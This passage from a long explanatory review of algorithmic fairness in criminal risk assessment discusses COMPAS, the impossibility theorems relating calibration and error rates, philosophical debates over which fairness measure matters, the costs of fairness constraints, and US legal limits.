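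Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate that recorded reoffending in the COMPAS data differs by 12% to 19% between Black and white people with similar recorded characteristics, and treat this difference as racial bias in the dataset. But these people may still differ in ways the data doesn't include, such as the poverty of their neighbourhood. Without a measure of offending that does not come from the police, researchers cannot tell from this estimate how much of the gap is bias.

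A real difference in offending would not mean that one group is naturally more inclined to crime. Mayson attributes such differences to segregation and a lack of resources and opportunity. She points out that which group offends most depends on the offence. For example, senior staff at financial firms, who are disproportionately white men, commit more than their share of high-stakes financial crime. Skeem and Lowenkamp point to inequality in neighbourhoods, schooling and employment, and Beck and Blumstein to poverty, job opportunities, family structure and local culture.

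Beck and Blumstein review research suggesting that the differences change with social conditions. One study found that Black people educated in states where more of their classmates were white had lower incarceration rates as adults. Another followed 80 large cities from 1960 to 2000 and found that Black and white arrest rates for homicide moved substantially closer together, although progress stalled in the 1980s and 1990s. These correlations do not show which conditions caused the change, but they are evidence against treating a group's current rate as permanent.

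The evidence supports different explanations for different offences. A substantial part of the recorded difference in robbery and serious assault probably reflects offending, while much of the difference in drug possession probably reflects enforcement. A tool that predicts any new arrest combines both kinds of offence, so the same gap in its scores could have a different cause in a county with many drug arrests than in a county with few.

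### Mayson's case for answering risk with support

Mayson argues that neither explanation is specific to algorithms. Any prediction is based on the assumption that past patterns will continue unless somebody intervenes. If the recorded event happened more often to Black people in the past, an accurate tool will predict that it will happen more often to them in future. The same is true of a judge who relies on experience and a defendant's record. Replacing the tool with the judge's intuition would leave the inequality in place and make it harder to measure.

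How an agency should respond to the disparity depends on what causes it. If enforcement has distorted the data, Mayson wants developers to predict an outcome that better represents serious crime, and to stop predicting if no such outcome exists. If the data do represent serious crime fairly, changing the tool cannot remove the disparity without making its predictions less accurate, so she would instead change what happens to people with high scores.

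Courts usually respond to high risk with detention or closer monitoring. Mayson proposes that they offer support by default, such as help with housing, work, education or drug treatment. She distinguishes risk from blame, because a court can punish a person for an offence they chose to commit, but a probability of future crime is not something the person has done. She also argues that detention prevents crime outside custody while it lasts, but is expensive and may increase offending later, and that the evidence for electronic monitoring is weak.

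Mayson accepts that courts would still need to detain a few people who pose an acute threat, and her proposal leaves punishment for past crimes in place. It is less certain that agencies would deliver the support. She cites focused deterrence, a policing strategy meant to combine social services with threats of harsher punishment for people at high risk of violence. In practice, police have tended to deliver the threats without the services.

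Her main example of success is a federal court programme in Philadelphia for people leaving prison. It accepts only people the PCRA rates at medium to high risk of violent crime. Judges ask participants what they need, and lawyers, probation officers and volunteers help them find homes and jobs, deal with old traffic fines and recover suspended driving licences. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were arrested again or lost their parole, compared with 35.8% of similar people outside the programme. The figures come from the court's own annual report, and Mayson discloses that she once volunteered there. Participants were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the comparison group in motivation or in other ways.

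Support can also bring more control. Skeem and Lowenkamp warn that people with high PCRA scores may get more surveillance and conditions along with more services. If a service is a condition of release, a judge can send someone who refuses it back to prison. A high score would still carry a risk of imprisonment, even though its stated purpose was to help.

Voluntary support would still leave the errors unequal, but it would change whom they harm. In the example of groups A and B, the 20 people in group A with a mistaken high rating would receive help they did not need, which is far less serious than detention. The more serious mistake would now be a low rating for someone who goes on to reoffend, because that person would miss out on help. This happens to 25% of the people who reoffend in group A and 50% of those in group B. A county could reduce that harm by also offering support to people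 with low scores, if it had enough places.

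## Why fairness measures conflict

In the hypothetical county with perfectly accurate scores, a high rating was correct equally often for groups A and B, but group A had the higher false positive rate. Whether that tool was unfair depends on which measure should count. ProPublica and Northpointe faced the same choice between measures with COMPAS. Under this explanation, the disparity comes partly from how fairness is measured, because an imperfect tool used on groups with different base rates will always look unequal on some reasonable measure.

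The problem is older than risk assessment software. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test, then showed that no test could meet them all.

### The equation behind the Broward figures

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) derived an equation that connects the measures in the Broward dispute. For a group of N people, p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FNR is the false negative rate.

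1. The number of people who reoffend is pN. The tool rates a share of them, 1 − FNR, as high risk, so it makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct high ratings.
2. For each correct high rating there are (1 − PPV) / PPV mistaken ones. If 60% of high ratings are correct, for example, there are 40 mistakes for every 60 correct ratings.
3. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the number of people who do not reoffend, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate.

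false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The Broward values give:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| p / (1 − p) | 0.51 / 0.49 = 1.04 | 0.39 / 0.61 = 0.64 |
| (1 − PPV) / PPV | 0.37 / 0.63 = 0.59 | 0.41 / 0.59 = 0.69 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| False positive rate (product) | 44% | 23% |

ProPublica's rates were 44.8% and 23.5%, and the small differences come from rounding.

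Most of the gap comes from the first row, p / (1 − p), which is 1.63 times as large for Black defendants as for white defendants when calculated from the unrounded counts. If the two groups had had the same PPV and false negative rate, the false positive rate would still have been 63% higher for Black defendants.

Equalising one measure therefore shifts the difference to another. Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of high ratings were correct and the false positive rate was 30%. With Broward's base rates, the tool would have to miss 58% of the Black defendants who were later re-arrested, but only 31% of the white defendants who were. All three measures can be equal only if the tool's high ratings are all correct or all wrong.

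The equation holds at every cut-off, so changing the cut-off cannot remove the conflict. Chouldechova found that, at every cut-off of 4 or above, COMPAS had roughly equal PPV for Black and white defendants but unequal error rates. Chouldechova also objects that the stricter cut-off preferred by some of ProPublica's critics misses many people who reoffend, an error that published estimates treat as 2.6 to 15 or more times as bad as a false alarm.

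### The proof for scores without a cut-off

One might suspect that the conflict arises only because the agency sorts people into two categories. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it does not. They considered scores that are probabilities, and three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people who score 30% have the outcome.
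- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The last two conditions are versions of equal false negative and false positive rates for scores that have no cut-off.

The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome, and y the average score of people without it. The average score of the whole group is then px + (1 − p)y. Calibration makes this average equal to the base rate, because at each score the share of people with the outcome equals the score. Therefore:

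px + (1 − p)y = p

which rearranges to:

y = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − x)

The last two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p / (1 − p) differs too, so the equation can give both groups the same y only if 1 − x is zero. Then x = 1 and y = 0, so everyone who will have the outcome scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%.

For example, groups A and B had calibrated scores and base rates of 40% and 30%. Among people who reoffended, the average score was 50% in group A and 40% in group B. Among those who did not, it was 33% in group A and 26% in group B.

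All three conditions can be met only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates. When base rates are equal, the equation is the same for both groups. A tool could then meet the conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, although that score would not distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people. Equal base rates do not guarantee that a tool will meet the conditions. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the tool with a judge's own estimates would not avoid the conflict.

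Smola and Smola extend the result to a third kind of measure, which requires the scores to have the same distribution in both groups regardless of people's later behavior. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can fully satisfy any two of the three kinds. They also prove that a tool can pass any finite list of fairness tests while the groups still differ on some further test, even when base rates are equal. This second result matters for fairness only if such a difference is unfair, which some philosophers deny.

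### How close a tool can get

An agency might accept small differences, but Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) found that the conflict weakens gradually as the permitted differences grow.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how much inequality must remain. Their equation assumes that the scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group:

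imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score. Both are weighted averages that give the most weight to outcomes or scores shared by many people from both groups. The mean squared error measures how inaccurate the scores are. The difference in group share is the difference between one group's share of the people who have the outcome and its share of the people who do not.

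In ProPublica's counts, Black defendants made up 66.3% of the Black and white defendants with a new arrest and 54.7% of those without one, a difference of 11.6 points. If each rating is treated as a forecast equal to the re-arrest rate of everyone who received it, the equation attributes about 56% of the total to imbalance, which was ProPublica's complaint, and the other 44% to miscalibration. Some of the miscalibration may come from merging ten scores into two ratings. By this calculation, the two-category version of COMPAS did not fully meet either side's standard.

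The equation also shows that a change that leaves accuracy the same can only exchange one kind of inequality for the other, while a more accurate score reduces the total. But an error against one group can cancel an error against the other in that total, so a small total does not guarantee that each difference is small. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) gives empirical support for improving accuracy. It found that tolerating small differences can make it feasible to meet several measures approximately, and that this tends to become easier as models improve.

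The conflict also depends on exactly what has to be equal. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) showed that a calibrated score can lead to decisions with equal error rates. In this hypothetical example, the agency treats everyone who scores above 40% as high risk:

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 200 of 400 | 100 of 400 |
| Higher score | 75% (150 of 200 reoffend) | 50% (75 of 150 reoffend) |
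| Lower score | 25% (50 of 200 reoffend) | 10% (25 of 250 reoffend) |
| False positive rate | 50 of 200 = 25% | 75 of 300 = 25% |
| False negative rate | 50 of 200 = 25% | 25 of 100 = 25% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 50% |

Every score can be correct and the error rates equal, with the same cut-off for both groups, without contradicting either theorem. The groups' PPVs still differ, as Chouldechova's equation requires, and so do their average scores among people with the same outcome. But the developers would have to design the scores to produce this result, which usually means making different decisions from those the most accurate predictions would support.

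Another option is to weaken calibration. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a looser condition called Spanning, which an algorithm can satisfy along with equal error rates outside trivial cases. An agency that adopted it would give up the full guarantee that a score means the same thing for each group.

### Why the base rates differ is a separate question

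These theorems explain why ProPublica and Northpointe could both analyse the same data correctly and still disagree, but not why 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. Kleinberg and colleagues make no assumption about where the outcomes come from, so their proof holds whether the gap reflects offending, policing or a mistake in the data.

Biased labels can create the conflict. In the earlier example of unequal policing, 40% of each group reoffended, but 20% of one group and 12% of the other were re-arrested. Because the re-arrest rates differ, no imperfect tool for predicting re-arrest could meet all three fairness conditions. If the label recorded reoffending instead, the base rates would be equal, and the theorem would no longer rule out meeting all three.

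Base rates can also change. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), the original theorems assume that a tool's decisions do not affect how people behave. That assumption is doubtful in criminal justice if, for example, detention makes people more likely to reoffend.

### Hellman's case for comparing errors

Since a tool cannot meet every measure, philosophers and lawyers have asked which ones matter for fairness. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute can appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike. ProPublica treats two people as alike if they later behave the same way, while Northpointe looks at whether they have the same risk.

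Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the two measures serve different purposes. With equal PPV, a judge can know how far to believe a high rating without knowing the defendant's race. But what the judge should do also depends on how bad a mistake would be. A juror who is 75% sure that one man punched another should find him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful finding of liability. Hellman thinks fairness is usually about how people are treated, so she gives more weight to the measure based on errors.

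Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal penalties. If every high rating adds the same penalty, the racial gap in average penalty among people who do not reoffend equals that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. At Broward's rates, if each high rating added ten weeks in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend about two weeks longer in jail on average than white defendants who did not reoffend. The calculation assumes that judges always follow the rating.

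Hellman prefers to measure the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In Broward County, it was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as though the county cared more about catching reoffenders among Black defendants and more about sparing non-reoffenders among white defendants.

Hellman accepts that this appearance can be misleading, because the ratio also depends on each group's base rate. She therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness and investigate. The data may be biased, or the tool may do what she calls "compounding injustice." For example, if Black defendants left school early because their schools were worse, a tool that counts their lack of education against them disadvantages them again because of that earlier injustice.

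This claim is more modest than ProPublica's and easier to defend. But both accurate and biased data can produce unequal ratios, so an investigator cannot use the ratios to tell which explanation is correct.

Hellman's main remedy is greater accuracy, which fits Elzayn and Goldin's equation. She suggests letting a model weight other inputs differently by race. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants. Hellman argues that US law allows some uses of race in a model, although developers often assume it forbids this one.

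### Hedden's coins and the replies

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) defends the opposite view with a thought experiment. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label, reports that chance as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 50%. The algorithm ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair.

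Suppose the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |

The rooms have the same base rate, but all the error measures differ because room A has more coins with a predictable result. Hedden examines eleven proposed measures, including Hellman's ratio, and finds that the algorithm fails ten. He concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness, since a fair algorithm can fail them. The ten include equal PPV, so his argument counts against part of Northpointe's defence as well as against ProPublica.

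Calibration is the only criterion that Hedden's argument does not rule out. He also argues in its favor that if a score of 70% meant different things for two groups, anyone using it would have to treat people differently according to their group. Calibration can still conflict with another common idea of fairness, that an algorithm should not use group membership. If the coins had no labels, but all those in one room landed heads 10% of the time and all those in the other 30%, the algorithm would have to use the room to be calibrated. In that case, Hedden would give up the rule against using group membership before he gave up calibration.

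Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that the coin example leaves out what makes most predictions about people controversial. A coin's label describes that particular coin, but a risk assessment tool judges a person from data about similar people. Viganò and colleagues argue that a fairness measure could be unnecessary for predictions about the coins and still necessary for risk assessment.

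Hedden had tried to show that the argument does not depend on coins. He imagines taking any calibrated tool that predicts real behaviour and randomly assigning the people it scores to rooms. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room. This partly answers Viganò and colleagues, since such a tool could have learned from other people's data. But being in room A does not affect anyone's schooling, income or contact with the police. Hedden acknowledges this difference and accepts that unequal errors can be evidence of unfairness. His example shows that an error gap is not unfair in itself, but it can't establish that the gap in Broward County was harmless.

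The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* surveys other replies that start from the circumstances of real groups. Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and developers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Grant points out that living in a poor neighbourhood can predict reoffending, which makes it hard for a poor person who would not reoffend to prove that they wouldn't. A perfectly calibrated score could still have this effect.

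Some critics question calibration too. Hu argues that a score calibrated for Black and white people, or for men and women, will be miscalibrated for some other group unless it is perfectly accurate, so an imperfect score never means the same thing for every group. For example, Hamilton found that a high COMPAS rating overstated the risk of Hispanic defendants. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that people do not usually regard a lack of calibration in hiring as unfair bias, and doubts that algorithms should be judged differently.

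As a compromise, Beigang proposes comparing only people who are alike in every respect except race, among whom a tool could have both equal PPV and equal error rates. This requires separating race from the traits associated with it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that those traits are part of what makes up a racial or gender group. Matching Black and white defendants on neighbourhood and police contact, for example, might remove the differences that a study of racial fairness should examine.

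Researchers have not agreed on a measure of fairness, but Hellman and Hedden disagree less than the original dispute suggests. Both treat unequal error rates as possible evidence of unfairness, but not as proof. They still disagree about calibration, which Hellman regards mainly as a guide to belief and Hedden regards as the only statistical measure that fairness may require. Both allow different cut-offs in some circumstances. *Fairness in machine learning* rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, except when a mistake harms one group more than another, for example when the same period in jail does more damage to people who are already poor.

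### Green's case for looking beyond the decision

Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the dilemma looks so severe because researchers consider only the moment of decision. He says the usual responses are either to choose calibration and accept unequal errors or to balance the competing measures openly. Both leave in place the policy of detaining people for being high risk and the conditions that gave the groups different risks.

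Green tests this view on a perfect tool, one of the exceptions to the theorem, which would be calibrated and make no errors. If Black defendants did reoffend more often, using it would still send a larger share of them to jail. Green argues that this would punish Black communities for conditions that discrimination helped to create, so meeting every measure in the COMPAS dispute would not be enough for justice. He also criticises Northpointe for writing that groups "happen to have different distributions of scores," as if the difference were an accident.

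Green proposes changes both before and after a court's decision. Governments can first reduce the differences in risk between groups by improving access to education, welfare and affordable housing, which research links to lower crime, and by decriminalising conduct that the law once targeted to control minorities. If base rates became equal, even an imperfect tool could meet all the fairness conditions. Courts can then reduce the harm of a high score by detaining fewer people and offering support, as Mayson also recommends. Green cites several jurisdictions that stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending.

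Equal base rates would remove one of the theorem's conditions, and less detention would make the remaining inequality less harmful. Neither change refutes the mathematics, and Green does not claim that it does. Equalizing base rates could take decades and depends on policies that courts do not control. A court can reduce detention much sooner, but as long as it detains anyone on the basis of a score, it has to choose a cut-off and decide which errors to accept.

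## What it costs to force error rates to be equal

An agency that sees unequal error rates as the problem can require the tool to make them equal. An imperfect tool cannot keep every other measure equal too, so the agency has to accept a loss elsewhere. Researchers disagree about how large that loss is and whether arrest records can measure it.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

The simplest method leaves the tool alone and changes the cut-offs. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out how to do this for any score. The agency needs past cases that record each person's score, group and outcome. It then takes four steps:

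1. For each group, it calculates the false positive and false negative rates at every possible cut-off.
2. It decides which rates must be equal.
3. Among the combinations of cut-offs that meet this requirement, it picks the one whose errors cost least, given how bad it considers each kind of error.
4. It applies to each new person the cut-off for their group.

In a hypothetical example, groups E and F have 100 people each, and the tool scores everyone correctly.

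| Risk of reoffending | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 people | 75 people |
| 40% | 20 people | 10 people |
| 60% | 10 people | 15 people |
| 80% | 40 people | none |

At first the county detains everyone above 50%. It then raises the cut-off for group E to 70% and lowers the one for group F to 30%.

| | E, one cut-off | F, one cut-off | E, own cut-off | F, own cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
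| Detained | 50 | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| False positive rate | 12 of 48 = 25% | 6 of 72 = 8% | 8 of 48 = 17% | 12 of 72 = 17% |
| False negative rate | 14 of 52 = 27% | 19 of 28 = 68% | 20 of 52 = 38% | 15 of 28 = 54% |
| Positive predictive value | 76% | 60% | 80% | 52% |

The county still detains 65 people, but it releases ten people from group E with a 60% risk and instead detains ten from group F with a 40% risk. About six of the ten it releases will reoffend, while about four of the ten it newly detains would have reoffended if released, so the number of people who reoffend after release rises from 33 to 35, or 6%. The number of people detained who would not have reoffended also rises, from 18 to 20.

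The false negative rates are still unequal. To equalise both rates, the county would have to make some decisions by lottery. For example, in group E it could detain a random 59% of the people with a risk of 60% or 80%. In group F it could detain everyone with a 60% risk and a random 77% of those with a 40% risk. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 15% and a false negative rate of 57%. But someone in group E with an 80% risk could go free while someone in group F with a 40% risk went to jail.

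The lottery is necessary because the tool separates reoffenders from other people better in group E than in group F. Equalizing the error rates makes predictions for group E no better than those for group F. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a decision-maker who is harmed by poor predictions has a reason to improve them for the group the tool serves worst. That is plausible for a bank, which loses money on bad loans. In criminal justice, errors mostly harm defendants and victims, so a county or software company has less reason to improve the predictions.

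### Constraints during training

Developers can also build the requirement into the model. Training normally searches for the weights that give the smallest prediction error. A developer can add a penalty for inequality:

quantity to minimise = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The gap can be any measure of inequality, such as the difference in false positive rates. When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. A larger λ allows more prediction errors in exchange for a smaller gap. Another option is to set a limit on the gap and find the most accurate model within it. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose keeping the difference in false negative rates within a small tolerance instead of requiring exact equality.

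Developers need to know people's race to train such a model, but the finished model does not have to use it. This approach makes it harder to tell who gains and who loses. If the model reduces the gap by giving less weight to prior arrests, for instance, scores fall for everyone with a long record, including white defendants.

### The estimated cost in Broward County

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* estimated what such requirements would cost in public safety. The researchers assumed that a county wants to maximise this quantity:

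benefit = violent crimes prevented − c × people detained

Here c is the harm of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. If c is 0.2, detention is worthwhile only for people with at least a 20% risk of violent crime. The best rule is therefore a single cut-off at c for everyone. Separate cut-offs mean detaining some people whose risk is below c or releasing some whose risk is above it, and either reduces the net benefit.

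The team then measured the loss on ProPublica's data, using 3,377 Black and white defendants. They trained their own model, without race as an input, to predict violent re-arrest within two years. It ranked people slightly better than COMPAS (AUC of 0.75 against 0.73). Every rule they compared had to detain 30% of defendants, roughly the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk for violence.

With a single cut-off, the model would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no violent re-arrest, it would have detained 32% of Black and 14% of white defendants. The researchers then imposed three fairness requirements in turn:

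| Requirement | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Detain the same share of each group | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Detain the same share of each group among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

A "low risk" defendant here is one the single cut-off would have released. With equal false positive rates, about one in seven detainees would be low risk in this sense, and an equal number of higher-risk people would be released instead. The 7% is a relative increase, so a county with 100 violent crimes by released defendants would have 107.

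These estimates treat all violent crimes as equally harmful and make no distinction between detentions, although jailing a parent who is a child's only carer does more damage than jailing someone without children. They also leave out long-term effects, such as any increase in offending that detention itself causes. The researchers selected cases by a rule similar to the one that caused the error Barenstein found, so the data probably overstate how often people were re-arrested, with an unknown effect on the percentages.

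A single cut-off doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, because calibrated scores can put a whole group below it, as in the earlier example of a tool that lost an input. The paper describes how a malicious developer could use this to release all white defendants, by giving each of them the white group's average score while sorting Black defendants carefully by risk. The researchers found no evidence that anyone has done this on purpose, but a developer could produce the same effect by carelessly leaving out useful information.

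### The argument that the cost is overstated

The estimates for Broward count arrests for violent crimes, not the crimes themselves. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that counting arrests overstates how much fairness constraints reduce public safety, because a constrained model that predicts re-arrest less well may predict reoffending just as well, or better. They see no loss of public safety if the constraint changes the ratings by no more than biased policing distorted the arrests.

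They first try to show that the COMPAS data are biased, using three methods meant to isolate the effect of race:

- Weighting counts some people more heavily than others, so that the Black and non-Black groups have the same mix of characteristics such as age.
- Matching pairs each Black person with a similar person who is not Black and discards anyone without a match.
- A causal forest, a machine learning method, sorts people into many small sets with similar characteristics and compares Black and non-Black people within each set.

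The estimates range from 12% to 19%. The article first describes them as the amount by which Black people's risk scores exceed those of otherwise similar people, and later as a gap in reoffending rates. Only the first description fits the data, because the main file of 60,789 records did not show who had reoffended. The unit is also unclear, because the tables list values from 0.12 to 0.19, which could be fractions of a point on COMPAS's ten-point scale.

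The larger problem is what "otherwise similar" means. COMPAS does not use race, so two people who matched on every input would get the same score. Any gap between matched people must therefore come from inputs the matching left out. The article claims to control for criminal history and socioeconomic status, but its list of variables has no count of prior arrests or measure of income. The list does include the recommended level of supervision, which presumably depends on the score itself. Controlling for supervision level would hide part of the gap, and leaving out prior arrests could make the gap look larger. Even prior arrests would be an imperfect control, since they depend partly on policing.

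Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also claim that models amplify the bias in their data. In the Broward file, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score. When the researchers trained a standard statistical model on the file, the ratio rose to 2.66 in its predictions. They attribute about 79% of the final disparity to the data and 21% to the model.

The article calls the file COMPAS's training data, but the file contains scores that COMPAS had already produced. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained to imitate COMPAS can exaggerate COMPAS's disparity, but not that COMPAS exaggerated a disparity in arrests. The article acknowledges that it tested common models and not COMPAS itself, but still concludes that COMPAS probably amplifies bias at least as much.

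Turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions can by itself cause this kind of amplification. If 60% of people in one neighbourhood have high scores and 40% in another, a model that uses only the neighbourhood will predict a high score for everyone in the first and nobody in the second, so a gap of 20 percentage points becomes a gap of 100. An agency that used the probabilities directly would avoid this.

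### What happened to accuracy

The researchers next trained models that had to give low ratings to equal shares of Black and non-Black people. The article reports that accuracy fell by 31% for Black people and 5% for others. When the models instead had to have equal error rates for the two groups, accuracy fell by 6% for Black people and rose by 2% for others. These figures apparently measure how well the models reproduced COMPAS's ratings, since the main file had no reoffending data.

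The article also gives counts from a follow-up file that does record re-arrests. The rates below are calculated from those counts and cover 1,244 people. Each constraint is compared with its own unconstrained model, and each pair of figures gives the rate for Black people first, then the rate for everyone else.

| | Unconstrained model 1 | Equal shares required | Unconstrained model 2 | Equal error rates required |
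|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 35% / 13% | 2% / 1% | 48% / 22% | 25% / 10% |
| False positive rate | 18% / 6% | 0.6% / 0.2% | 27% / 10% | 8% / 3% |
| False negative rate | 41% / 69% | 95% / 96% | 24% / 50% | 51% / 72% |
| All ratings that proved correct | 74% | 66% | 77% | 76% |

The model with equal shares treats the groups alike mainly because it rates almost nobody as high risk. It rated 23 of the 1,244 people as high risk and missed about 95% of those who were later re-arrested. Rating everyone as low risk would have been correct 65% of the time, almost as often as the model was.

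The second constraint gives the argument more support, because accuracy hardly changed. But the model made 102 fewer false positives and 110 more false negatives, which nearly cancel out only if both kinds of error are equally bad. The error rates also remained unequal. The model gave about half as many high ratings as the unconstrained model, so the figures reflect both the constraint and greater leniency. The earlier Broward study avoided this problem by fixing the share detained at 30%.

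If arrests are biased, some of the additional errors may not be real errors, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai have no measure of offending to show how many. Policing bias is unlikely to explain why a model misses 95% of re-arrests in both groups. Their objection is also weaker against the 7% estimate than against predictions of any arrest, because that estimate uses violent arrests, over which officers have less discretion.

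Biased arrests also create a problem for the constraint, because error rates that are equal when measured by arrests may be unequal when measured by actual offending. Requiring the algorithm to flag an equal share of each group avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on outcomes, but it corrects the bias only if the groups reoffend at similar rates. An agency that distrusts its arrest data therefore needs outside evidence about offending both to choose a constraint and to estimate the tradeoff.

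### Equally accurate models with smaller gaps

Developers may be able to reduce some of the disparity without reducing overall accuracy. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, point out that developers can usually build many models that are equally accurate overall but make errors on different people. Some of these models will have a smaller gap between groups, but developers rarely find them by accident because they normally compare models only on performance.

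Developers search for a less discriminatory algorithm by varying the inputs, the treatment of missing data and the training settings, then comparing the resulting models on disparity as well as accuracy. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a shorter version of the article, describes a search at Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess loan applicants. An independent monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants. The monitor then tried every possible subset of the model's inputs and found alternatives with less disparity and comparable performance.

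This does not contradict the finding that fairness constraints worsen performance in Broward County. That finding comes from comparing each constrained rule with the best rule for a given set of risk estimates, whereas Black and colleagues start from a model that is not the best possible. Their argument also allows small differences in performance. Swapping a person with a 51% risk for one with a 49% risk barely affects accuracy, but swapping someone at 80% for someone at 20% affects it much more. A search can therefore remove a small gap with less loss of accuracy than a large one.

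Cofone and Khern-am-nuai apply the argument to COMPAS and conclude that a less discriminatory alternative almost certainly exists. But Black and colleagues limit their argument to employment, housing and credit, and say that criminal justice needs separate analysis. They also measure disparity by how often each group is selected, so a model that meets their definition could still have unequal error rates. No one will know how much a search could achieve for a risk assessment tool until someone tries it on a court's own data and tests the result on new cases.

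### Legal limits in the United States

Setting separate cut-offs by race may be unconstitutional. A court could release a Black defendant and detain a white defendant with the same risk. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* concludes that such a rule would probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test US courts apply under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The government would have to show that the racial classification served a compelling interest and was narrowly designed to achieve it.

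Constraints applied during training may be easier to defend, because the finished model does not need to classify anyone by race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai add that a constraint should not count as affirmative action if it only undoes a model's amplification of bias. The strength of that argument depends on their evidence of amplification.

Federal statutes on employment, housing and credit also allow people to challenge rules that look neutral but disadvantage one group, an effect known as disparate impact. The business must then justify the rule, and even if it can, it may lose if an alternative would serve its needs with less disparity. Black and colleagues argue that businesses should have to show they searched for such an alternative before using a model. According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), a range of federal and state regulators had already told firms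 to search for one. These statutes do not cover bail or sentencing, so they give a defendant no way to challenge a risk score.

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Only Congress can change the statutes, but the order makes federal agencies unlikely to adopt the duty that Black and colleagues proposed. A county can still ask a developer to compare several models that do not use race and to report the error rates of each. If the county then chose a model because of its effect on racial groups, a court might have to decide whether that choice was a racial classification.

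## How courts and agencies use the scores

After choosing a model, a county must still decide how judges should use the scores, though judges can usually ignore them. If judges depart from a tool's recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score, outcomes will differ by race even if the score is fair. On this explanation, the disparity comes from the policy that turns scores into recommendations, or from how people respond to them.

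The error rates in the COMPAS dispute cannot show this problem because ProPublica compared ratings with later arrests, not with judges' decisions. A mistaken high rating adds no jail time if the judge releases the defendant anyway, and a low rating doesn't help a defendant the judge detains.

### From a score to a recommendation

An agency groups the scores into risk bands and usually recommends a default decision for each band. The judge sees the band, the recommendation, or both, and then follows or overrides the recommendation.

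*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist that Kentucky's pretrial system used from March 2011 to July 2013. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points. A missed court date, a misdemeanour conviction, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse each added 2, and lacking a verified means of support added 1. The maximum was 24, and totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. A court officer told the judge the risk level, but not the score, in a phone call that lasted a few minutes.

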